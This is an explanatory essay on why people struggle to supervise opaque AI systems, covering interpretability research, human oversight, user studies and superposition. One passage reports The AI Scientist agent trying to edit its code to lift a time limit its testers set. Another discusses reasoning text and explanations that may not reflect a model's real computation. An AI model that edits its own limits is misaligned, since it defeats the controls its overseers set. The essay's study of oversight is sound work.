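# Why opaque AI reasoning is hard for people to supervise

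## What it means to supervise a system one cannot follow

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque when the person who has to judge its output cannot follow how the system reached it. Research on how people work with machines often starts from the premise that people find the behaviour and reasoning of AI systems difficult or impossible to understand. Common citations for this premise are two papers on interpretability, by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017) and by Zachary Lipton (2016). *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that the pressure to build more advanced systems will probably also make them more opaque, and that people may then have little reason to trust them.

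The Dutch tax authorities put some of their staff in this position. In 2013 they adopted a "risk classification model" that scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked from government documents and an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority. The model had several dozen weighted risk factors, and an application's risk score was the total of the points for each factor it met. The tax authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically. The highest-scoring ones went to a civil servant, who could label an application fraudulent but received no information about why its score was high.

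One factor in the risk score was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. A reviewer who knew only that a file was rated high-risk had the applicant's papers but no way to tell why they had been flagged, and so could not discount the points added for foreign nationality or object to them. Tens of thousands of parents and caregivers were falsely accused of fraud, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The score was one cause among several. Amnesty International also lists harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and pressure to recover enough money to pay for the fraud checks.

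### Models, reasoning text and agents

The arithmetic of the Dutch score is simple enough to write down. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if an application meets the criterion for factor *i* and 0 if it does not, and let *w*ᵢ be the points for that factor. Then the score is

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The *x*'s are the inputs, the *w*'s are the parameters and *s* is the output. A model, in this sense, is a calculation that turns inputs into an output, and its parameters settle how. With a few dozen factors, a clerk who had the list of weights could check any score with a pencil. (The Dutch model also had a self-learning part that changed it over time, so the clerk would have needed the current list.)

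Most present-day AI systems have the same ingredients in far greater numbers, with many steps between input and output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI, describes the usual method, deep learning. A neural network passes its input through layers of small units. Each unit computes a weighted sum much like the one above, applies a simple function to it, and sends the result to the next layer. In a network for images, the first layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the network's mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The units come to detect whatever patterns help reduce those mistakes, without anyone choosing the patterns.

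Developers train AI systems because for many tasks nobody can write the rules down. Most people can recognise a friend's face but could not begin to state the rule in terms of pixels. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) comes close to defining AI tasks as those for which no clear-cut method exists. It adds that AI decisions often rest on thousands or millions of factors, which makes the systems hard to test. When a hand-written program produces an odd output, a supervisor can ask the programmer what a given line is for. The programmers of a trained network wrote the training procedure but did not choose the weights, so they may not know what a given weight does.

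A language model is a network of this kind that takes text as input and produces text, a small piece at a time. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This reasoning text, also called chain of thought, improves results on hard problems and looks like something a supervisor could check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning text answered "sugar cube" and then justified every line, explaining that a white sugar cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning system went through the lines first, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean.

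The defence of the sugar cube is a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after the output and does not necessarily describe how the model computed it. Reasoning text comes before the answer and can influence it, so a supervisor has more reason to pay attention to it. Experiments are needed to determine how much more.

An agent is an AI system, today usually built around a language model, that plans and carries out many steps with tools, such as running code or browsing the web. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) point out that users hand over to an agent both the work and the judgement about how to do it. They call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". One of their examples is The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate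 research. The team that tested it limited how long an experiment could run. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Agents also act quickly and leave long records, which makes them harder to supervise.

### Three sources of opacity

In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people may be unable to follow a system. A company or state may keep the system's workings secret. The person looking may lack the technical training to read code or mathematics. Or a machine-learning system may calculate with very many quantities at once, in a way that does not match how people reason and find meaning.

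The Dutch reviewers' main problem was secrecy. If the tax authorities had shown them the factors and weights behind each score, most of the mystery would have gone. Training courses can similarly help people who lack the skills. Neither remedy fixes the mismatch. The developers of open-weight models, for example, publish the parameters for anyone to download, but even an expert with all the relevant training cannot say, from reading those billions of numbers, why the model gave one answer and not another.

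*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque "in practice" when it has too many nodes and weights for even a competent person to go through them all. It is opaque "in principle" when nobody, including its developers, is in a position to understand it, for instance because its layers have no meaning that people can identify. The paper holds that virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways, at least in core aspects. "In principle" seems a strong phrase for this, since better tools may later reveal a meaning that nobody can identify today. Still, the two difficulties are different, because more time would help a reader get through a large model but would not help them interpret a number that stands for nothing people have a word for.

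Both belong to Burrell's mismatch, which is why supervision can fail even when the supervisor is an expert with full access.

### What oversight asks of a person

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Because the activity is deliberate, an organisation has to assign the job to someone and train them for it, so a bystander who happens to notice a mistake does not count. The person with the job is the overseer, who may also be the system's ordinary user, and the displays and controls they work through are the oversight interface. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely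 and less severe, so a reviewer who conscientiously reads and signs every form but never prevents anything does not meet the definition.

The same paper distinguishes three increasingly demanding aims: handover, error detection and synergy. Its running example is a tool that examines head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. Handover means the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the tool goes down, the radiologist reads the scans alone and needs to know what state the work is in, but hardly anything about how the tool calculates. Error detection means noticing that a particular output is wrong while the tool appears to work normally, as when it assigns a low probability to a scan that shows a bleed.

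Synergy means relying on the system's correct outputs and overriding its wrong ones well enough that the person and system together do better than either would alone. Suppose the tool flags a bleed so faint that the radiologist would have missed it, and the radiologist looks again and still sees nothing. Always overruling the tool in a disagreement would limit the pair to the radiologist's own accuracy, and always deferring would limit it to the tool's. The radiologist can't tell from the scan whether the tool is right, so they need some other basis for deciding when to trust it. The case for understanding the system, or at least for knowing when it tends to be right, therefore grows stronger as the goal of supervision becomes more ambitious.

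The law and the professions have made oversight a duty. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. In American medicine, the Federation of State Medical Boards declared in 2024 that physicians are answerable for any harm from the AI they use, according to *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026). In the same policy, the Federation acknowledged that physicians may be unable to explain precisely how a complex system arrived at its recommendation.

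### Why the power to intervene is not enough

Passi and Singh break effective oversight of agents into four components, which also apply to simpler systems. Knowledge is an adequate understanding of what the system can do, what its limits are and how it tends to fail. Observation is seeing enough of what the system is doing and being able to interpret it. Control is being able to direct the system, for example by restricting the data it can access or requiring confirmation before certain actions. Intervention is stepping in soon enough to pause, correct, reverse or shut down what the system is doing.

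In the agents studied, builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. There are also commercial reasons, since customers like a product that finishes the job without interrupting them. But a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

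*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study from *npj Digital Medicine* in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians could overrule the AI, but their accuracy still fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly. Most did not notice the decline, and an overseer who believes that a tool is still right nine times in ten has little reason to overrule it.

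This was a laboratory task on a single skill, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The AI also failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. This arguably makes the result more worrying, because a sudden failure should be easier to notice than a gradual one.

### From calculation to intervention

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that people often fail to reach an effective understanding even when each output comes with an explanation. Developers may supply more explanatory material than anyone can absorb, leaving overseers to rely on intuition or follow the advice blindly. An explanation is only one step toward understanding, and the other steps can fail independently of it.

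Supervision can fail at several points between a model's calculation and a person's intervention. The calculation may be too large and too strange for a person to follow. An explanation of it, from the model itself or from a separate tool, may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not match the process that produced the output. The overseer can misread even a faithful explanation, and may then accept an output that is wrong, which researchers call overreliance. Even if the overseer makes a sound decision, the intervention may fail because the interface offers no suitable control or the agent has already deleted a file.

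An overseer can sometimes check a system's output against independent evidence without following its reasoning. For example, a radiologist can read a scan before looking at the AI tool's score.

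## What Doshi-Velez and Kim, and Lipton, argued

The two papers, often cited together, are short critical essays for machine-learning researchers, and neither reports an experiment. When they appeared, many researchers were calling their models "interpretable" without defining the word. Doshi-Velez and Kim, and Lipton, asked why people want interpretable models and how to tell whether a model is interpretable.

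### Problems with a part missing

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a human understands. They argue that people need it because they have goals for these systems other than accuracy. Passengers want a semi-autonomous car to be safe, and regulators want credit scores not to discriminate. Accuracy is easy to measure, but nobody can list every test a safe car would have to pass or every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. Developers therefore train the system on a problem that leaves out part of the real goal.

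Doshi-Velez and Kim call this gap in the stated goal incompleteness. It is a barrier to both training and evaluation, since an algorithm cannot optimise an unstated goal and a test cannot score it. But a person who hears the system's reasons can compare them with everything they care about, including what they never managed to write down. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanation is one way, among others, to make the effects of such gaps visible.

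Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. When several sensors together estimate a missile's position, the estimate may be off, but engineers can calculate how far off it is likely to be and allow for that. They can't calculate such a margin when the problem itself is incomplete. For example, if a lender leaves fairness out of the problem, the credit model's error rate can be just as low whether or not the model discriminates, and more data of the same kind will not help.

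The paper describes five situations of this sort. A scientist may want to gain knowledge from a model, but no formula measures how much knowledge a model contains. Engineers may be unable to list all the circumstances in which a complex system could fail. A notion such as fairness may be too abstract to encode, and a developer who protects some groups may still miss a bias nobody anticipated. A system's objective may be a stand-in for the real goal, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and prediction quality, may conflict, and people may have to settle the trade-off case by case because they don't know exactly how one affects the other.

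Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that some systems need no explanation. Their examples are ad servers, postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, which all work without human intervention. Ad servers need no explanation because a badly chosen advertisement does little harm. A collision-avoidance system could do a great deal of harm, but people may trust even an imperfect one if engineers have studied the problem well and validated the system in real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim thus concede that a good record can take the place of understanding.

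The rest of the paper is about how to measure interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim complain that researchers relied on the feeling that "you'll know it when you see it". Some declared that a type of model, such as a list of rules, was interpretable, and then looked for the best model of that type. Others assumed that a system people found useful must somehow be interpretable. Neither approach shows whether an explanation that suits a scientist with days to study it will also suit a clinician at the bedside. The paper proposes three levels of evaluation, from tests with real users on real tasks to formal measures that involve no people.

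### What a test score leaves out

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how researchers score models. The usual scores need only the model's predictions and the correct answers, so researchers can calculate them for any model, however opaque. If people who already have the score still ask for an interpretation, they must care about something the score doesn't measure. Lipton argues that the demand for interpretability arises from a mismatch between the formal objective of training and the real consequences of using the model.

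Some mismatches arise because people cannot turn an aim into a number. An employer may want a hiring algorithm to find productive people while being ethical and lawful, but nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics. Others arise because the world changes after training, sometimes in response to the model itself. Lipton's example is the credit score of the American company FICO, which shows that a model people can interpret may still be badly matched to its purpose. FICO uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability, partly because people can interpret it. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as before, although this does not make them better able to repay.

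Lipton's remarks on trust bear most directly on supervision. Someone deciding whether to give up control to a model needs to know which cases it gets wrong, as well as how often it is wrong. If trust were only confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model would deserve it and interpretability would serve no purpose. Suppose a model and a doctor each misjudge ten patients in a hundred. By checking the model, the doctor could in principle correct all of its mistakes if they misjudge different patients, but none if they misjudge the same ten.

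### The pneumonia model

Both arguments apply to a case that Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, described in 2015. In the mid-1990s a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

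The project also tried a less accurate method that learned readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the data, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the care that had been keeping them alive.

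A test score could not reveal this flaw, because asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. The hospitals needed to know who would be in danger without admission, but the models had learned who died given the treatment each patient actually received. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, the problem was incompletely specified, and the researchers could see the gap because they could read the rule.

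Caruana and colleagues are certain that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to remove it, for instance by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but they could find the weight responsible and change it from negative to positive, or to zero.

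Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features for each, and fitted a kind of model that people can inspect. A generalised additive model gives every feature its own curve and adds up the results:

*s* = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *β*₀ is a baseline and each *f* is a curve of any shape, so the risk from age, for example, can stay flat until 50 and then climb. Their version also has terms for certain pairs of features, such as age and cancer, which it displays as heat maps. The formula *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ) converts the total *s* to a probability of death. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to a total of about −2.2. At age 86, the age curve adds about 0.35. If all the other terms are zero, the total rises to about −1.85 and the risk to about 14%. A doctor can trace any prediction back to its terms in this way.

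The additive model with pairs reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to inspect. It had also learned the asthma pattern, as well as two patterns the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the risk, probably for similar reasons. In the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana suggests that the old neural network had learned about chest pain too, but nobody knew because the rule-based system happened to have no rule about it. People therefore can't rely on a readable model to show what an unreadable one has learned from the same data.

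Caruana (2022) has since pointed out that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive, and under that care asthma does lower the risk. People therefore can't tell from the model alone whether the asthma term is a mistake, because that depends on what they use the model for.

Someone also had to know that asthma is dangerous. The model's age curve jumps at 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not say why. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be an artefact of the model. The display made the jump visible, but explaining it would take more data or medical knowledge.

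### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Lipton also separates properties that researchers had been lumping together. Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency concern how a model works, while post-hoc explanation concerns what else people can learn from the model.

A model is simulatable if a person could take its inputs and parameters and carry out every step of the calculation in reasonable time. The Dutch benefit score, with its few dozen weights, would qualify. Lipton argues that no type of model is automatically simulatable. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If every path has 20 questions, the tree has 2²⁰ endpoints, or about a million. A clerk could follow one applicant's path in a few minutes but could never take in the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests distinguishing the size of a model from the work needed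 for a single prediction. A linear model with enough factors is unmanageable in both respects, and may be less transparent than a small neural network.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning a person can grasp. For example, one step in a medical decision tree might check whether the patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. A decomposable model can still be too large for a person to simulate. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. Nobody could keep all the terms in mind, but the researchers could list the ones that mattered most for a given patient. The model predicted a 93% chance of readmission for one patient, largely because of 40 previous hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year.

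Lipton warns against taking a model's parts at face value. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and immune deficiency. If frail people get vaccinated more often and the model has no other sign of frailty, vaccination will look like a risk factor. The asthma weight was misleading in a similar way, because it included the effect of intensive care.

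Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single best solution, even on new data. Lipton observes that deep learning offers no comparable guarantee, although it works very well in practice. Such a guarantee matters to a developer who has to retrain a model automatically, but it hardly helps an overseer judge a single output.

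A post-hoc explanation may be useful even if it doesn't show how the model works. People mostly explain their own decisions after the fact too. A diagnostic system might support its conclusion that a tumour is malignant by showing the most similar tumours from its training data. Other methods highlight the parts of an image that most influence the output, or train a second model to describe the first one's decisions in words. Developers can add such explanations to an opaque model without making it less accurate.

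Lipton uses these distinctions to dispute the popular claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent. But to match a deep network's accuracy, they often need heavily processed inputs that mean little to a reader, whereas the network can start from words or pixels. Deep networks also learn rich internal representations, which suit some post-hoc methods. The argument about inputs seems incomplete, because Lipton's own definition of decomposability also requires every parameter and calculation to have a meaning, and in a deep network they rarely do.

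### Plausible explanations and lost accuracy

Lipton cautions that post-hoc explanations can mislead, especially when developers design them to satisfy people's subjective demands. A developer who rewards explanations for being convincing may, deliberately or not, get explanations that are convincing but wrong. Lipton compares this to university admissions, where officials have disguised racial or gender discrimination by attributing decisions to qualities such as "leadership" or "originality". An overseer who saw only the stated reason would have no cause to object.

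Lipton also warns that transparency can conflict with performance. Transparent models might win doctors' trust in the short term but hold back improvements in health care if more accurate opaque models were available. He argues that people should make sure the desire for transparency is justified, and isn't just an institutional prejudice against new methods, before they give up accuracy. The pneumonia project gave up accuracy when it chose a model with an AUC of 0.77 over one with 0.86 on one of its datasets. It had a good reason, but a model that ranks patients less accurately can harm them too.

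The accuracy lost by using a transparent model depends on the task. Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, cite considerable evidence that simple models do nearly as well as complex ones on many tasks, including some in criminal justice and health care. But Weld and Bansal, in *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, noted in 2018 that text, images, audio and video can have millions of features, and that the interpretable models of the time did not perform nearly as well on them as deep networks. Language models work with text, so the additive model's success with 46 medical features gives little reason to expect that a readable model could replace them.

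### What the citation can support

Researchers who cite these two papers for the claim that AI is difficult or impossible to understand have fairly good support for "difficult", but less for "impossible". Lipton remarks in his introduction that "the inability of humans to understand these models seems problematic", and he later describes the training of deep networks as working for reasons researchers do not understand. But the remark is a premise taken from earlier work, and most of his paper is about what understanding a model would even mean. Doshi-Velez and Kim treat interpretability as something researchers had yet to learn to measure. Their complaint that nobody was measuring it properly hardly shows that people have no understanding of AI.

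Neither paper supports the claim that opaque models are impossible to understand. Lipton argues against ranking linear models above deep networks in interpretability, which would make little sense if deep networks were beyond understanding in every respect, and Doshi-Velez and Kim expect explanations to help in many settings. Applying the papers to AI "reasoning" is also a stretch, because neither examines anything like the reasoning text of a present-day language model, or an agent that works through a long task. Lipton deals mainly with supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples to match inputs with outputs. The revised version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, from 2018, describes the predictive models of the day as "not capable of reasoning at all".

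The stronger claim, that people cannot understand how a system reasons, needs different evidence. Researchers would have to show that the calculation is more than a person can follow and that no explanation offers a faithful substitute that people can use. Those who make the claim do tend to argue this way. The technology site Built In calls many AI models "difficult or impossible to understand" because they contain more interactions than a person can take in. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) describes the reasoning of agents as "unobservable" on the grounds that scientists cannot reliably infer an agent's internal states and that an agent's answers to questions may not reflect how it actually reasoned. Essays from 2016 and 2017 cannot settle whether these arguments hold for current systems, which researchers would have to test by experiment.

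### How later research used the papers

Works that discuss the papers in any detail tend to describe them accurately. Vaughan and Wallach, who write about how people interact with machine learning, credit Lipton with setting out criteria such as simulatability, and Doshi-Velez and Kim with pointing out "the difficulty of evaluating how intelligible a system is". Researchers would face that difficulty even if users found a particular system easy to follow. Vaughan and Wallach argue that researchers should start with particular people and their goals, then run experiments to test whether a technique helps those people.

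Critics of the field read the two papers similarly. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) presents both as responses to a lack of consensus and rigour. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) draws on Lipton for the criticism that research on explainable AI lacks a proper statement of its problem, and on Doshi-Velez and Kim for the difficulty of judging how good an explanation is. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018), which covers visual displays of neural networks, cites Lipton on the field's conflicting definitions. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) adopts Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition but notes that researchers still disagree about it.

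Weld and Bansal come closer to the common claim, writing that AI software often produces "complex behavior that is difficult for people to understand". They attribute this to deep search and to fitting huge networks to huge datasets. They take the hiring example and the notion of simulatability from Lipton, but prefer a less demanding test. They say people understand a model to the extent that they can predict how changing one input would change the output. For example, a linear model might judge whether a review is favourable by adding up weights for thousands of words. No reader would want to redo the sum, but anyone can look up the weight of "dreadful" and work out how removing the word would affect the result. This test is probably closer to what an overseer needs, since people often object to an output by asking whether some fact should have made a difference.

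*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) cites both papers, along with three other works, for the claim that developers may struggle to describe what a system can do in terms that make sense to its users, even when the model is small or specialised. This is much weaker than "difficult or impossible to understand". It also concerns what a system can and cannot do, which a user might know well without any idea of how the system calculates, just as an experienced driver may know how a car behaves on ice but nothing about its engine.

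### Difficulties that opacity does not explain

Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, draw on earlier research and their own work as designers and teachers to explain why designers struggle with AI. They identify two sources of difficulty: uncertainty about what a system can do and how well it will do it, and the complexity of what it may produce. They do not treat opacity as the root cause.

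Yang and colleagues use these criteria to sort AI systems into four levels. Level 1 systems, such as face detectors, have known capabilities and few possible outputs, and Yang and colleagues hold that they present designers with no special difficulty. Level 4 systems, such as search engines and automatic email replies, go on learning after release and produce open-ended outputs. Designers cannot easily anticipate when such a system will fail, and a simple mock-up with fixed rules behaves too differently from the real system to be a useful test. Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Profiling Artificial Intelligence as a Material for User Experience Design* (2020), puts a decision-support system for doctors at Level 1 and text generation at Level 4.

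Opacity does not follow the same order. A face detector may well be a deep network whose weights no one can interpret, but it gives one of a few answers, and its designers can test it on thousands of photographs and record its errors. A text generator may never produce the same paragraph twice, so a record of its past errors is less useful for predicting its next output.

The framework describes designers' problems and rests on its creators' synthesis of experience, so it does not show how well overseers perform at each level. Simple outputs are not enough for good supervision. The Dutch civil servants had only a single risk score to assess, but they could not judge it without the reasons behind it. With today's agents, overseers may face both kinds of difficulty at once. Bansal and colleagues list several obstacles, including the "massive and opaque architectures" of the underlying models,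 a constantly changing range of tasks, uneven competence across them, and outputs that vary with the wording of a request and from one run to the next.

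## Why a person cannot follow the model's calculation

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person could carry out its whole calculation in reasonable time. For example, a linear model might estimate the price of an apartment from eight features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Someone with the list of weights would do eight multiplications and add the eight products to a baseline price, for a total of 16 steps. That would take 16 seconds at one step a second, though with realistic prices and a pencil it might take a few minutes.

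DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. It has 671 billion parameters, but it does not use all of them at once. DeepSeek divided most of the layers into sub-networks called experts, and the model sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them. About 37 billion parameters take part in the calculation for one token. Each needs roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the total is

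2 × 37 billion = 74 billion steps per token

A year has about 31.6 million seconds. A person who did one step a second without sleeping would need about 2,300 years to check a single token, and about 2.3 million years to check a thousand tokens of reasoning text. These figures are underestimates because they leave out the work of comparing each token with the ones before it.

### Small models already strain people

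People have trouble with models far smaller than this. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which first circulated in 2018, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. In the first, 1,250 people recruited online used a linear model to help them estimate apartment prices in New York City. The model had either two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, or eight. Some people could see the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The researchers made sure that all the models gave the same predictions, so any difference in people's behavior had to come from what they saw.

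Participants guessed each prediction before seeing it, which is close to a direct test of simulatability. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed most accurately. But the researchers found no sign that these people made better use of the model by following its predictions more closely.

The test apartments included some odd ones, such as a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms that the model priced much too high. An attentive person could have noticed the problem and adjusted the estimate, but people who could see the model's weights did this less well than people who saw only its price estimate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, meaning that participants who were busy with the weights paid less attention to the apartment.

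The participants were not property experts and had little at stake. An estate agent would probably have noticed the extra bathrooms whether or not they saw the model's weights. Still, the models were very simple, and showing people how they worked made the models' errors harder to catch. Advances in AI since 2018 don't change that result, because the difficulty came from how people divided their attention.

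Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, examined what makes a readable model hard to use. The team included Doshi-Velez and Kim, whose earlier paper had called for controlled experiments of this kind. The models were short lists of if-then rules about imaginary aliens, which recommended meals in one setting and medicines in the other. Participants had to work out what the rules would recommend, check whether a given recommendation was consistent with them, or say whether changing one input would change the result. The researchers recruited 150 people online for each of six experiments.

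In one experiment, researchers varied the length of the rules people had to follow, the number of times terms were repeated, and the number of new concepts. A rule might define a new term as a combination of two symptoms, then use that term in later lines. Longer rules and new concepts both slowed people down, and new concepts had the larger and more consistent effect. Accuracy changed much less, so most people could still reach the right answer if they took the time.

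The questions about changing an input were the hardest. That is a bad result for supervision, because Weld and Bansal's test of understanding is whether a person can answer such questions. The participants also had nothing else to do. A clinician with a waiting room full of patients may be unable to use an explanation that takes an extra 20 seconds, even though the delay may be harmless in an experiment.

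### Rudin's case for simple models

In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin argues that people should avoid the problem by choosing models they can understand. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand.

Part of her objection to explaining a black box with a second, simpler model is that if the simple model agreed with the black box on every case, nobody would need the black box. If it agrees on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a person looking at one case cannot tell which group it belongs to.

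Rudin also denies that people usually have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. When the data come as a table of meaningful features, she reports, simple and complex models often perform about equally well once the analyst has prepared the data carefully. She expects this because many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and a large enough collection of good models is likely to include a simple one.

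One of her examples concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The company that sells it keeps the formula secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. A judge can apply these rules from memory. A defence lawyer can object that the first rule counts being male against the defendant, the kind of objection the Dutch civil servants could not make about nationality.

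Rudin seems to be right about decisions like this, and the readable additive model for pneumonia is a similar case. The apartment experiment qualifies her advice but doesn't refute it, because a developer or auditor can find a bad weight in a readable model in advance, even if showing all the weights to the person handling each case does more harm than good.

Rudin's argument does not help with tasks for which no simple model exists. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can summarise a patient's letters, translate a contract or fix a bug in a program. Rudin describes readable networks that recognise images by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples, but they choose from a fixed list of answers and still rely on a deep network to decide which parts look alike. An organisation can sometimes divide the work. A language model might copy the income and family size from an application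 letter into a form, and a simple published scoring rule could then decide the claim. A reviewer could check the form against the letter and the score against the rule. Dividing the work does not help when the difficult part of the job is the writing or the judgement.

### Looking for parts that mean something

A person may be able to understand a model without doing most of the 2,300 years of arithmetic, if the model divides into parts that the person can check separately. An accountant checks a company's annual accounts this way, examining parts such as wages and rent without repeating every sum. Lipton's second property, decomposability, is whether a model has such parts.

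The small units described earlier are also called neurons, and they are the obvious place to start. Each neuron produces a single number, its activation, and researchers say that the neuron fires when this number is far from zero. In a language model, each of the neurons that researchers usually study has a fixed list of numbers. The model multiplies this list by the neuron's activation and adds the result to a running total, which it passes from layer to layer. People can interpret a neuron by collecting the texts that make it fire, or by working out what it adds to the total.

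Early attempts to interpret neurons by what makes them fire were discouraging, because some neurons fired for several seemingly unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, one well-known neuron fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. These neurons are a serious obstacle to supervision because a person who sees one fire does not know which of those things it is responding to.

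The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several neurons. For example, a network with two neurons can represent three concepts, A, B and C, as arrows of length 1 from the centre of a clock face, pointing to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. One neuron's activation records how far an arrow points up or down, and the other's records how far it points left or right. To test for a concept, the network multiplies the current pair of activations by that concept's own pair and adds the two products. If only A is present, the test gives 1 for A and −½ each for B and C, so the network can tell them apart. If A and B are both present, it gives ½ for each of them and −1 for C, so the network can still tell which concepts are present. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out and every test gives zero.

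Superposition therefore causes little interference as long as few concepts occur together, and they rarely do, because most concepts are absent from most sentences. But the up-down neuron in this example responds to all three concepts, so a reader can learn very little from its activation alone. In a real network with thousands of neurons per layer, a reader would have to find the patterns of activation that represent concepts before following the calculation.

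Researchers built sparse autoencoders to make a model's activations easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite those activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. The features are often easier to name than polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, but they only approximate the original model and can miss parts of what it computes. A person or another model still has to study examples to work out what each feature represents.

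### Are neurons clean after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped find the early evidence for superposition, argued that the field had misread that evidence. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons have a meaning people can grasp, and that researchers can study them without first training a second network to untangle them.

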